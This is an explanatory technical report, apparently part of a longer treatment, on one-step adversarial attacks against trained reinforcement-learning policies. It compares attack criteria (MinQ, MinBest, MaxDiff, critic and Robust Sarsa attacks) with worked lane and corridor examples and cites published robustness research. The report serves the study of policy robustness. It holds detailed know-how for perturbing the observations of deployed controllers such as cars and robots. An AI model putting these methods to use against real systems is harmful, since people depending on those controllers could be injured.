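# One-step adversarial attacks in Markov decision processes and their effect over long horizons

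## Background: sequential decisions and bounded perturbations

A one-step adversarial attack makes a trained decision-making program fail by slightly altering what it observes or does at each moment. The attacker chooses each alteration by a criterion for that moment alone, without planning later ones, so researchers also call the attack greedy or myopic. The program is trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which software learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) lists driving, robotics, network security and power-grid control among the uses where such failures would matter.

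An attack that looks only one step ahead can often be effective against a program that runs for hundreds of steps. Each altered action changes the situation in which the program takes its next action, so a greedy attack of this kind can ruin a whole episode (one run of the task from start to finish).

### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of a decision problem that unfolds in steps. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and R(s,a) is the reward for taking that action there. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps from now by γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, a reward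 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, so losing distant rewards can substantially reduce a policy's total discounted reward.

A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes these probabilities, which makes the policy vulnerable to adversarial attacks, but the definitions don't depend on how the probabilities are computed.

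Consider a lane-keeping car that can be at the left edge of its lane, in the centre, at the right edge, or in a ditch on either side. At each step it steers left, drives straight or steers right, and steering moves it one position in that direction. A step that begins in the centre earns a reward of 1, a step that begins at an edge earns 0.5, and a car in a ditch earns nothing and stays there. The policy drives straight in the centre and steers back towards the centre from either edge. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

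The value V(s) is the discounted reward that the policy expects from state s onwards. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

In the centre the car earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which sums to 10. At an edge it earns 0.5 and returns to the centre one step later, so the value there is 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5.

The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s, whether or not the policy would choose it, and following the policy afterwards. Steering right from the centre gives 1 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 9.55. Steering right from the right edge gives 0.5 and then leads to the ditch, so its action value is 0.5. The advantage of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s), which is −0.45 for steering right at the centre and −9 at the right edge, so the same action loses twenty times as much value at the edge.

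The negative of the advantage is the one-step loss, which is the return lost if an attacker changes this action and no later one. The restriction to one action matters a lot because Q is calculated as if normal driving resumes right after the swerve, which doesn't happen under a continuing attack.

### What the attacker may change

Attacks of this sort began with image classifiers. In Schott and colleagues' formulation, the attacker starts from an input x and looks for an altered input x′ that changes the network's output as much as possible while staying within a distance ε of x. A change too small for a person to notice can alter the output of many classifiers.

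*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) describes how this idea applies to sequential decisions. At each step, the attacker observes the true state s and gives the policy under attack, called the victim, an altered state s̃. The victim draws its action from π(·|s̃), but the environment moves on from the true state s. In the lane example, the attacker might change the camera's reading to "left edge" while the car is in the centre. The car then steers right, as it would at the left edge, and ends up at the right edge.

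The victim has finished training and learns nothing during the attack, and the attacker can't change the environment's rules. Corrupting the training data, known as poisoning, is a separate subject. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same setup, in which the attacker changes the observed state but not the underlying MDP.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four points at which an attacker could interfere: the environment's actual state, the victim's observation, the action before it reaches the environment, and the reward before it reaches the victim. This report deals with attacks on observations and actions. Observation attacks have the larger literature, and the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places them among the most extensively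 studied attacks in the field.

Without a limit on perturbations the problem is trivial, because an attacker who can show the victim any observation can usually induce any action the victim ever takes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) therefore assigns each state s a set B(s) of permitted substitutes. In the paper's experiments, B(s) contains every observation that differs from the true one by at most ε in each coordinate. For Atari games, where the observation is a screen image with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, ε is 1/255, or one brightness level on a 256-level scale. For a simulated hopping robot, ε is 0.075 on normalised sensor readings.

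Perturbation limits don't compare well across tasks. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the limit applies to raw sensor coordinates, before any rescaling inside the victim, so a given ε means something different on each robot. The attacker's knowledge also varies. Most of the work discussed here assumes a white-box attacker, who has access to the victim's network. The attacker in the 2026 paper has only recordings of safe runs of the task, which need not come from the victim.

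For action attacks, the budget limits how far the attacker may shift the action or, if the victim's policy is stochastic, the action probabilities. All these budgets apply to each step separately. An attacker may instead have a budget for a whole episode, such as a maximum number of steps at which to interfere.

### Altering an observation amounts to altering the policy

Zhang and colleagues gave the name "state-adversarial MDP" to an ordinary MDP with a fixed budget set B(s) for each state s. An attack is a function ν that assigns to each state s an observation ν(s) in B(s). The victim in state s then acts according to π(·|ν(s)).

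In state s, the car behaves as if its policy there were π(·|ν(s)). Zhang and colleagues describe this as the victim and the attack merging into a single policy, which can be evaluated like any other. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) builds its account of attacks on this equivalence. Altering the observation at s replaces the victim's action distribution there with one that the victim would produce at some state in B(s). The reachable policies are those that result from all permitted attacks. Action attacks fit the same description, since they replace the distribution at s directly.

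In the lane example, suppose the attacker may misreport the car's position by one place. When the car is at the right edge, the camera can show "right edge" or "centre", so the attacker can make the car steer left or drive straight on. The attacker can't make it steer right, because the car only does that when the camera shows "left edge", which is two places away. With a budget of two places, the attacker can make the car steer right into the ditch.

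A doctored observation that leaves the victim's action unchanged does no harm, either immediately or later, as Schott and colleagues point out. An Atari screen has thousands of pixels, but the game has at most 18 actions, so the attacker ultimately controls only a short list of action probabilities. Once those probabilities are known, how much a given change of policy reduces the victim's reward depends only on the environment, not on the victim's network, as Sun and colleagues note.

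Zhang and colleagues proved a bound on how much value a victim can lose when an attacker changes its action probabilities. The change at each state is measured by the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any set of actions. The loss under the best attack is at most the largest such distance times 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest absolute reward. At γ = 0.99, this multiplies the distance by about 19,800 times the largest absolute reward. No attack can reduce the value by more than 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 1%. If the victim always takes its top-rated action from a small set of actions, the distance at each state is 0 or 1, so the bound is uninformative once the attack changes the action in even one state.

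### The attacker's own decision problem

Write W(s) for the attacked value, the discounted return that the victim expects from s while a given attack continues, and W*(s) for its value under the best attack within the budget. Zhang and colleagues showed that W* obeys a Bellman equation of its own:

W*(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|s̃) [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) W*(s′) ]

It looks like the equation for an ordinary decision-maker choosing the best action, except that the chooser is now the attacker, the choice is an observation, and a minimum stands where the maximum would be. That resemblance is exact. Treat the victim and its environment together as one large environment, and the attacker faces an MDP. Sun and Zheng write it out:

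- The states are the original states, and the attacker's action in state s is the doctored observation s̃.
- The transition probability is Σₐ π(a|s̃) P(s′|s,a): the victim reacts to s̃, and the environment reacts to the victim.
- The reward is −Σₐ π(a|s̃) R(s,a), the victim's expected reward with the sign reversed.

A best attack on a fixed victim is therefore an optimal policy of an ordinary MDP. Zhang and colleagues enforce the budget by giving the attacker such a low reward for any s̃ outside B(s) that no optimal policy would choose it. Standard results for MDPs then apply, so there is a best attack that needs no randomness or memory of earlier steps, and the same attack is best from every starting state. Repeatedly applying the equation for W* to any initial guess converges to W*.

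In the lane example, an attacker with a budget of one place reports "left edge" when the car is in the centre, which sends it to the right edge. The attacker then reports "centre" at every step, which keeps the car at the edge. The car earns 0.5 per step there, so the edge has a discounted value of 5, and the value of the centre falls from 10 to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. With a budget of two places, the attacker sends the car from the centre to the edge and then into the ditch, and the value of the centre falls to 1.45.

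Zhang and colleagues give a starker case. Their toy environment has three states and two actions, γ is 0.99, and the attacker may show any state as any other. The optimal policy is worth 100 from every state when nobody interferes and 0 from every state under attack, because the attacker can always display a state in which the victim would do what is wrong here. A victim that ignores its observation and flips a coin is worth 50 either way. (The budget is absurdly generous, so the example proves what is possible and says nothing about what is typical.)

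McMahan and colleagues extended the result to all four points of interference, singly or in combination. They split each time step into four sub-steps, one for each thing the attacker might corrupt, and discount each sub-step by the fourth root of γ so that the full step is still discounted by γ. The attacker's problem is again an MDP, only polynomially larger than the original, so standard planning methods can compute a best attack in polynomial time. An attacker who knows neither the environment nor the victim's policy can learn a best attack by interfering over many episodes. Defence is much harder, because finding even an approximately best policy for the victim against an attacker who will respond to it is NP-hard when observation attacks are possible.

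"Polynomial time" here means polynomial in the number of states, so the computation can still be impractical. If the state is a screen image, the number of states is astronomical, and the attacker has just as many perturbed images to choose from. Sun and colleagues raise this objection to solving the attacker's MDP directly, and they designed their own planned attack, which chooses present perturbations in view of later ones, largely to avoid the problem. A greedy attacker avoids it by scoring each candidate perturbation on some quick criterion, such as how unlikely it makes the victim's preferred action, and then moving on to the next step.

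### Great harm and the greatest harm

Fooling a policy at a single step is a lot like fooling a classifier. When the victim picks the top-rated action from a list, Zhang and colleagues even treat that action as the "correct label". The difference is that a policy's action can affect the states that follow, while a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't change the next photograph.

In the attacker's MDP, a classifier labelling a series of photographs is the special case in which P(s′|s,a) doesn't depend on a. The future term in the equation for W* is then the same for every s̃, so the attacker can ignore it, and the greedy attack, which does the most damage on each photograph, also does the most damage overall. This argument fails when actions influence the next state, and maximizing immediate damage becomes a separate problem from maximizing total damage.

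We can ask two questions about a greedy attack. One is whether it does great harm, which we can judge by comparing the victim's value under the attack, W, with its unattacked value, V. The other is whether it does nearly the greatest harm possible, which we can judge by comparing W with W*, the value under the strongest attack within the budget. According to Sun and colleagues, greedy attacks often reduce the victim's reward effectively but aren't guaranteed to be the strongest. In their example of a victim near a trap, the greedy attacker keeps the victim from taking the best action at each step, while the strongest attacker leads it into the trap.

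In the lane example, the gap is zero. An attacker who forces the reachable action with the lowest Q at each step sends the car to the edge and holds it there, which gives the same 5.5 as the best attack. This result is specific to this road, and calculating Q doesn't show whether the gap will be zero.

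## Choosing what a one-step attack minimises

One-step attackers choose each perturbation by a score, and these scores differ greatly in how much of the future they include. In the lane example, a greedy attacker that forced the reachable action with the lowest Q did as much harm as the best attack. A greedy attacker that tried to lower the next reward would have had no basis for choosing an action, because a step on that road earns the same reward whichever way the car steers.

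A single state with three actions makes the difference concrete.

| Action | Victim's probability | Immediate reward | Q | One-step loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 1 | 10 | −0.95 |
| b | 0.3 | 0 | 9.5 | −0.45 |
| c | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 7.05 |

Without an attack, the victim's value here is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.05, and the last column is that value minus Q. The loss is negative for a and b because forcing either removes the victim's 10% chance of taking c, the only bad action. Suppose that for each action the attacker has a permitted observation that is certain to make the victim take that action.

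### Immediate reward and action value

The most short-sighted attacker minimises the reward of the present step:

min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|s̃) R(s,a)

This attacker needs to know the victim's policy and the reward for each action, but not how the environment changes state. In the example, the criterion picks b, the only action with no immediate reward. This raises the victim's expected return from 9.05 to 9.5, so the attack helps the victim. In a game like Pong, where the score changes only when somebody misses the ball, on most steps every action earns zero reward and the criterion can't rank them.

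MinQ puts the action value in place of the reward:

min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|s̃) Qπ(s,a)

The value-aware attack picks c, and the expected return falls to 2. Actions a and c earn the same immediate reward, so they differ only in later rewards, which Q already includes. A value-aware attack is greedy, but it accounts for the later consequences of the action it alters.

Both criteria score an action by R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) U(s′), where U(s′) is the return the attacker assumes will follow from the next state. The immediate-reward attacker sets U to zero, MinQ sets it to the unattacked value V, and the best attack sets it to W*. MinQ therefore leaves out only the attacker's own later moves, but this can change which action it chooses. Suppose action b leads to a state where a continuing attacker could destroy nearly all the remaining reward, so that b is worth 0.5 in total instead of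 9.5. Action c earns 1 immediately and, if no later reward is negative, is worth at least 1. A planning attacker would then choose b, while MinQ would still choose c.

MinQ comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* by Pattanaik, Tang and colleagues (2018), who devised their attacks largely to train more robust policies. The paper's supplement gives a formula for what it calls the optimal adversarial policy, which chooses the observation that leads to the lowest sum of the current reward and the discounted V* of the next state. V* is the value function the victim uses to pick its actions. This formula is MinQ for a victim that plays optimally, and it is the right one for an attacker who perturbs only once.

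Researchers also write MinQ in a second form, which first finds the worst action and then pushes the victim towards it. For a victim that always takes its top-rated action, *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines the worst observation as any permitted s̃ for which

argmaxₐ Q(s̃,a) = argminₐ Q(s,a)

In words, the action that looks best in the false state is the worst one in the true state. There may be no such observation within the budget. At the right edge of the lane, for example, an attacker with a budget of one place can't induce the worst action, steering right. The most harmful action it can induce is driving straight on, which has a Q of 0.5 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 9.05. The expected-Q form of MinQ finds this action automatically, but the targeted form needs a rule for cases where it can't induce its target action.

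### Lowering the probability of the preferred action

MinBest uses neither rewards nor values. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, introduced it in what they describe as the first study of adversarial examples shown to a reinforcement-learning policy after training. Let a* be the action to which the victim gives the highest probability in the true state. The attacker solves

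min over s̃ in B(s) of π(a*|s̃)

The attacker needs only the policy network. The criterion treats a*, the victim's preferred action, like the correct label in image classification. It therefore assumes, as Huang and colleagues state, that the victim is good at its task and that a* is the optimal action.

To find the perturbation cheaply, they used the fast gradient sign method. Write J(x) = −log π(a*|x), so that raising J lowers the probability of a*. If J were a linear function w·x of the input, and each pixel could move by at most ε, the largest increase would come from moving every pixel by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. A neural network isn't linear, but its gradient supplies the weights of a linear approximation close to x. The perturbation is therefore

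η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(x))

The method is fast because one gradient calculation produces the whole perturbation. Such small changes can matter because their effects on J add up across the input. The victims in this study took the last four screens as input, each 84 × 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. If each number moves by 0.001 in the direction that increases J, the linear approximation of J grows by about 28 times the average size of a gradient component.

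The deep Q-network (DQN), one of the three training methods in the study, needed a small adjustment. A DQN calculates a Q value for each action and always takes the action with the highest value. A tiny change of input usually doesn't change that choice, so the gradient of the choice is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction. To calculate the perturbation, the researchers converted the Q values into probabilities proportional to e^Q, but the victim still chose its actions deterministically.

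They attacked policies for four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and averaged each score over ten episodes. In many cases ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more. This ε is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so rounding to 8-bit values erases the perturbation. The result shows how sensitive the networks are, but at that ε an attacker would have to alter the numbers after the software has converted the 8-bit image.

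The drop was larger when the attacker could concentrate the same total change on a few pixels. In Pong, the best such perturbation added a fake ball below the real one. DQN policies were more vulnerable than those trained with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) or asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). An attacker without access to the victim's network could calculate perturbations on a separately trained policy for the same game. These did less damage but still lowered the score considerably in most games, even when the two policies had been trained with different methods.

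Later work mostly replaces the single large step with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker takes several smaller gradient steps and moves back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves the permitted set. This searches the set better but doesn't change the criterion.

In the three-action state, an attack meets that criterion once the victim stops choosing a. If all the probability goes to c, the expected return is 2. If it is split between b and c in the victim's usual ratio of three to one, the return is about 7.6. If it all goes to b, the return is 9.5, which is better for the victim than no attack. MinBest scores these outcomes equally, and which one occurs depends on how the network's output changes near s. The method can still do a lot of damage in practice, because in many states most alternatives to a well-trained policy's choice are bad. But it doesn't distinguish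 harmful alternatives from harmless ones, and a victim with several almost equally good actions has many harmless alternatives.

### Moving the output as far as possible

A robot's actions are usually continuous quantities, such as the torque at each joint, so there may be no short list from which to knock out the favourite. Zhang and colleagues proposed the maximal action difference attack, here MaxDiff, for this setting. It looks for the observation that changes the victim's action distribution the most:

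max over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|s) log [ π(a|s) / π(a|s̃) ]

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum. For the many robot policies that output a mean action and add random noise of fixed spread, the criterion reduces to the squared distance between the mean actions at s and s̃, with each component's squared difference divided by its noise variance. The divergence is smallest at the true observation, where its gradient is zero, so gradient steps alone can't move the search away from that point. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the steps.

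Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, credits a similar attack to Mandlekar and colleagues (2017), who maximised the squared change in the policy's mean output. Control engineers reach the same criterion differently. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, start from the attacker's full problem, which is to minimise total reward over a whole sequence of perturbations. An attacker who knows the reward function and the dynamics and can differentiate both can apply gradient descent to this problem directly, as Barbara and colleagues did for a pendulum in windows of 50 time steps. When part of the system is unknown or not differentiable, attackers commonly maximise the output change at each step instead, regardless of the effect on the final reward, as Barbara and colleagues did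 for Pong.

Like MinBest, MaxDiff requires only the policy network. The argument for it comes from the bound in the previous section, which guarantees that a small enough change in the victim's action distribution causes only a small loss. But a large change doesn't guarantee a large loss, and may cause none. If the lane task had continuous steering, MaxDiff would give the same score to a shift left and an equal shift right, even at the right edge, where the left shift brings the car back to the centre and the right shift puts it in the ditch.

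In the three-action state, MaxDiff happens to do well. If each forcing observation leaves the other two actions with the same tiny probability, the divergence is greatest for c, because the victim takes it least often. Swapping the Q values of b and c makes b the disastrous action and changes the victim's unattacked value to 7.55. MaxDiff still picks c, so the attack raises the return to 9.5.

### When the policy itself reveals the worst action

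MaxDiff found c through its low probability, and it's natural to ask whether this was luck. A good policy avoids bad actions, so an attacker might be able to read the action values off the policy and carry out MinQ without knowing Q. Wang proves that this works exactly under one condition. The victim must be soft-optimal, meaning that its probabilities satisfy

π(a|s) ∝ exp( Qπ(s,a) / μₛ )

where μₛ is a positive number that may differ from state to state. When μₛ is small, the victim almost always takes the best action. When it's large, the victim chooses more evenly.

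The relation comes from a constrained optimisation. Fix the action values and look for the probabilities that maximise Σₐ π(a|s) Qπ(s,a), subject to the policy keeping at least a certain entropy, which is to say a certain amount of randomness. If every action keeps a positive probability, the solution has the exponential form above. Taking logarithms gives Qπ(s,a) = μₛ log π(a|s) + a constant. Substituting this into MinQ's objective gives

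Σₐ π(a|s̃) Qπ(s,a) = μₛ Σₐ π(a|s̃) log π(a|s) + a constant

The constant stays a constant because the probabilities π(a|s̃) add up to 1. Since μₛ is positive, minimising the left side is the same as maximising −Σₐ π(a|s̃) log π(a|s). This quantity is the cross-entropy of the perturbed policy relative to the clean one. It's large when the perturbed victim often takes actions that the clean victim would rarely take. The attacker can compute all of it from the policy network. (The pseudocode printed in the paper steps in the direction that would lower the cross-entropy, so anyone implementing the attack should follow the formula instead.)

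The algebra is sound, but the result depends on the condition. Wang writes that a policy is often optimal by the time anyone deploys it, but ordinary optimality isn't enough. An ordinary optimal policy can put all its probability on one action, which leaves every other action at zero with no ranking among them. The theorem needs a policy that optimally trades off return against randomness, so that the size of each probability, and not just its rank, gives information about Q.

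The victim in the three-action state fails this test. Its probabilities for a and b fit the formula only if μ is about 0.72, and those for a and c only if μ is about 4.5. With μ at 0.72, a soft-optimal victim would take c about once in 100,000 times, not once in ten. The probabilities do have the same order as the Q values, so a cross-entropy attacker who can force any action still picks c. But if the attacker cannot force c, maximising cross-entropy can choose the weaker attack. Suppose one permitted observation makes the victim always take b, and the only other makes it take a 80% of the time and c 20%. The cross-entropy attacker chooses the first, because its cross-entropy is 1.20 against 0.87, and leaves the victim with an expected Q value of 9.5. MinQ chooses the second, which leaves 8.4.

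Real policies may also violate the condition by ranking actions in a different order from their values. Once training has made two actions rare, the victim seldom tries either, so the network is under little pressure to give the worse one the lower probability. Wang accepts that the soft-optimal relation fails early in training but uses the cross-entropy attack then anyway, expecting policy and values to align gradually. The paper's Atari experiments can't show how closely they align, because both attacks they compare rely on the relation. The paper's version of MinQ also ran without a Q function and inferred the worst action from the policy. Neither attack was stronger in every game. A direct test would estimate Qπ separately and check whether it rises linearly with log π(a|s).

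### When the estimate of Q is wrong

In theory, MinQ accounts for long-term effects better than the other criteria, but it needs the true Qπ, which an attacker rarely has. Attackers usually substitute a critic, a network that learns to estimate values alongside the policy during training, and its errors can make MinQ target the wrong action. Suppose that in the three-action state the critic overrates c at 9.8 and values the other two actions correctly. MinQ then forces b, which the critic rates lowest, and leaves the victim with a value of 9.5. A MinBest attack that shifts the probability to b and c in their usual proportion would be stronger, leaving about 7.6.

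Such errors are most likely for the actions an attacker is looking for, because a critic learns from what the victim does and a competent victim seldom takes terrible actions. Searching for the lowest-valued action makes this worse, because it favours actions whose value the critic underestimates. If the victim is a DQN, its Q values also differ from Qπ unless its policy is optimal. As Huang and colleagues explain, a DQN's Q values approximate the return from playing optimally after the current action, whereas Qπ is the return from continuing with the victim's actual policy.

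Zhang and colleagues found a problem with critic-based attacks on robot policies that is separate from the critic's accuracy. With continuous actions, the attacker starts from the true observation s⁰ and repeatedly adjusts a false one, s^k, to lower Q(s⁰, π(s^k)), the value of taking in the true state the action that the false observation induces. The original procedure of Pattanaik and colleagues used the gradient of Q(s^k, π(s^k)) instead. That gradient combines the change in the victim's action with the change in how good the false state would be if it were real, which is irrelevant to what happens to the victim. The procedure then tried points along this direction and kept the point s̃ with the lowest Q(s⁰, π(s̃)), so it applied the correct criterion, but only to candidates found with the wrong gradient. Zhang and colleagues report that correcting the gradient made the attack more successful.

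The problem is worse with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method whose critic estimates only V(s), with no separate value for each action. To run a critic attack on PPO policies, Zhang and colleagues had the attacker show the victim the permitted state with the lowest V. But V(s̃) is the value of actually being in s̃, and the victim is only shown s̃. In the lane example, when the car is in the centre, the attacker reports an edge because an edge has the lower value, and the car swerves. When the car has reached the right edge, the attacker can report "centre", with value 10, or "right edge", with value 9.5. It reports the right edge because that value is lower, but this is the car's true position, so the car steers back to safety. Under this attack the centre is worth about 7.6, compared with 5.5 under MinQ.

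The measured effect on PPO policies was correspondingly inconsistent. The V-based attack reduced the average reward of a simulated hopping robot from 3,168 to 1,799, but that of a walking robot only from 4,620 to 4,589. For a simulated humanoid, the average rose from 5,271 to 5,495. That increase may be chance, since the unattacked scores varied a lot and the difference over 50 episodes is only about 1.5 standard errors. The evidence of an increase is clearer for two walking robots that Zhang and colleagues had trained to keep their actions steady under perturbation. Their averages rose by 107 and 85 points under attack, about four and seven standard errors, although each figure describes a single trained policy. A likely reason is that a victim shown a worse position than its real one acts more cautiously, which can increase the reward of a robot that has to stay upright.

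Robust Sarsa is the remedy that Zhang and colleagues offer. The victim no longer changes, so the attacker can watch it act and learn a fresh estimate of Qπ, without using the critic from training. Sarsa, the older method that gives the attack its name, learns from sequences of state, action, reward, next state and next action. It adjusts Q until Q(s,a) is close to r + γQ(s′,a′), the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next pair. Robust Sarsa minimises the squared error of that match plus a penalty:

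Σ [ r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]² + λ Σ max over â near a of [ Q(s,â) − Q(s,a) ]²

The penalty discourages the estimate from changing sharply when the action changes slightly. Without it, the network may have steep slopes that don't reflect the environment, and an attacker using the gradient will follow them. The attacker then uses the learned Q for the corrected MinQ attack, or combines it with MaxDiff's score in a weighted sum.

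The penalty made a large difference to some victims. A Sarsa critic without it lowered the PPO hopping robot's reward only to 2,757, while the otherwise identical robust critic lowered it to 779. For the walking robot, the figures were 2,225 and 914. A pendulum-balancing policy trained by a different method kept its perfect score of 1,000 against the plain critic but fell to 92 against the robust one. The humanoid was an exception, scoring 716 against the plain critic and 1,036 against the robust one, so smoothing can also remove real slopes.

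This approach requires more of the attacker than MinBest or MaxDiff. The attacker must watch the victim for long enough to learn Q. Zhang and colleagues also tried several values of λ against each victim and kept the critic whose attack left the lowest reward. Comparing these attacks requires a simulator or some other place to rehearse whole episodes. However, learning Q doesn't require access to the victim's network. An attacker who can alter actions directly, rather than through the observation, could learn Q from the victim's states, actions and rewards alone, then search for the permitted action with the lowest estimated Q.

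## Tracing how one-step harm adds up over an episode

The one-step losses over an episode add up to exactly the total harm, as long as we sum them at the states the victim passes through under attack. This holds even though each loss leaves out the attacker's later moves.

### The performance difference lemma

This result is the performance difference lemma. Kakade and Langford (2002) used it in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* to study how much training can improve a policy. An attack also changes the victim's policy, usually for the worse, so the same lemma with the sign reversed gives the harm.

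Let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be the states that the victim passes through under attack. Let aₜ be the action it takes at step t after the attacker has interfered, and rₜ the reward. Since Qπ(sₜ,aₜ) is the expected value of rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁), the one-step loss at step t is, on average,

ℓₜ = V(sₜ) − rₜ − γV(sₜ₊₁)

Now discount each loss by γᵗ and write out the first three:

- ℓ₀ = V(s₀) − r₀ − γV(s₁)
- γℓ₁ = γV(s₁) − γr₁ − γ²V(s₂)
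- γ²ℓ₂ = γ²V(s₂) − γ²r₂ − γ³V(s₃)

When we add these lines, γV(s₁) appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and so does γ²V(s₂). All the intermediate values cancel. What remains is V(s₀), minus the discounted rewards, minus a single leftover value, γ³V(s₃). As we add more steps, the leftover term shrinks to zero, because γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. The discounted rewards average to W(s₀), the return under attack. Therefore

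V(s₀) − W(s₀) = Σₜ γᵗ E[ V(sₜ) − Qπ(sₜ,aₜ) ]

Kakade and Langford multiply all values by 1−γ. The version here uses ordinary values, as does the proof in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025). If the attack depends only on the current state, we can also group the terms by state:

V(s₀) − W(s₀) = Σₛ n(s) ℓ(s)

Here ℓ(s) is the expected one-step loss in state s, and n(s) is the discounted number of visits to s under attack, so a visit at step t counts as γᵗ.

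The lane example shows why the discounted one-step losses add up to the full harm of an attack. When the attacker sends the car from the centre to the edge, the one-step loss is 0.45, which assumes that the edge is worth 9.5. The edge is worth much less under a continuing attack, but the losses on later steps account for the difference. With a budget of one place, the car loses 0.45 at every step, and the discounted sum is 4.5, the difference between 10 and 5.5. With a budget of two places, the car loses 0.45 at the centre and 9 at the edge. The discounted sum is 0.45 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.55, the difference between 10 and 1.45.

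The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker chooses actions, so the lemma holds for greedy, planned and random attacks. *Beyond No Regret* (2021) proves it without discounting for episodes with a fixed number of steps, where V and Q also depend on how many steps are left. This version suits benchmarks that report an episode's total reward.

*On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) generalises the lemma by replacing V with any bounded function U of the state. The sum then equals U(s₀) − W(s₀). This is useful to an evaluator who has only an imperfect critic and calculates each loss from the rewards and next states that actually occurred. The critic's errors at intermediate states cancel, so the total is wrong only by the critic's error at the starting state. The losses assigned to individual steps can still be badly wrong, so the evaluator may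 blame the wrong step.

### When the losses can cancel

Suppose the attacker minimises Qπ exactly and may show the victim the true observation. Showing the true observation causes an expected loss of zero, and the attacker's best choice is at least as harmful, so every term in the sum is zero or positive. A MinQ attack of this kind therefore never raises the victim's expected return from any state, and the total harm is at least the loss from the first step.

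Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, include this safeguard in their MinQ search. The search starts with the Q value of the victim's preferred action and accepts a false state only if the action the victim prefers there has a lower Q value in the true state. Their MinBest procedure has no such check.

MinBest, MaxDiff and the immediate-reward attack can therefore all produce negative losses, as forcing action b did in the three-action state. An episode under one of these attacks may include both helpful and harmful changes, and the helpful ones could offset several large losses. A small change in the final score therefore doesn't show that the victim resisted the attack at each step.

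MinQ also loses the guarantee when the attacker's Q is wrong or when the attacker can't leave the victim alone. Russo and Proutiere ran a gradient version of Pattanaik and colleagues' attack on policies for LunarLander, a simulated landing task. At ε = 0.05, the average discounted return rose by 0.4% for one victim and by 1.3% across three. These small increases may be due to chance. But they fixed the perturbation size at the full ε instead of trying several sizes, to save computing time. The attacker therefore could not skip a step on which every available change would help the victim. The attack also relied on a learned critic. An exact MinQ attack could not have raised the expected return, so a clear rise in such a test would indicate a fault in the attack.

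### A corridor with a slippery floor

In the lane example, each attack settled into a simple pattern. A corridor with random slips shows more fully how losses accumulate. The corridor has positions 0, 1 and 2, and a drop at position 3. The victim earns a reward of 1 for each step that begins at 0, 1 or 2. Once it falls, it stays at position 3 and earns nothing more. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

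The victim always tries to move inward, towards 0, but the floor is slippery, so it moves outward instead with probability 0.1. At position 0, an inward move leaves it where it is. At every step, the attacker can reverse the victim's chosen direction. I call this a push. A pushed victim moves outward with probability 0.9 and inward with probability 0.1.

Without an attack, the Bellman equations are:

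- V(0) = 1 + 0.9 [ 0.9 V(0) + 0.1 V(1) ]
- V(1) = 1 + 0.9 [ 0.9 V(0) + 0.1 V(2) ]
- V(2) = 1 + 0.9 [ 0.9 V(1) + 0.1 × 0 ]

Their solution is 9.93, 9.85 and 8.98 for positions 0, 1 and 2. Even position 2, right beside the drop, is worth nearly as much as position 0, because the victim usually gets away from the drop.

A push shifts 0.8 of the probability from the inward position to the outward one. The one-step loss is therefore 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8) times the difference in V between them. At position 0 this is 0.72 × (9.93 − 9.85), or about 0.06. At position 1 it is 0.72 × (9.93 − 8.98), or 0.68, and at position 2 it is 0.72 × (9.85 − 0), or 7.09.

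Next we need the discounted visits for a victim that starts at 0 under a constant attack. The starting visit counts as 1, and every other visit comes from a neighbouring position one step earlier, or from position 0 itself when the victim stays there:

- n(0) = 1 + 0.9 [ 0.1 n(0) + 0.1 n(1) ]
- n(1) = 0.9 [ 0.9 n(0) + 0.1 n(2) ]
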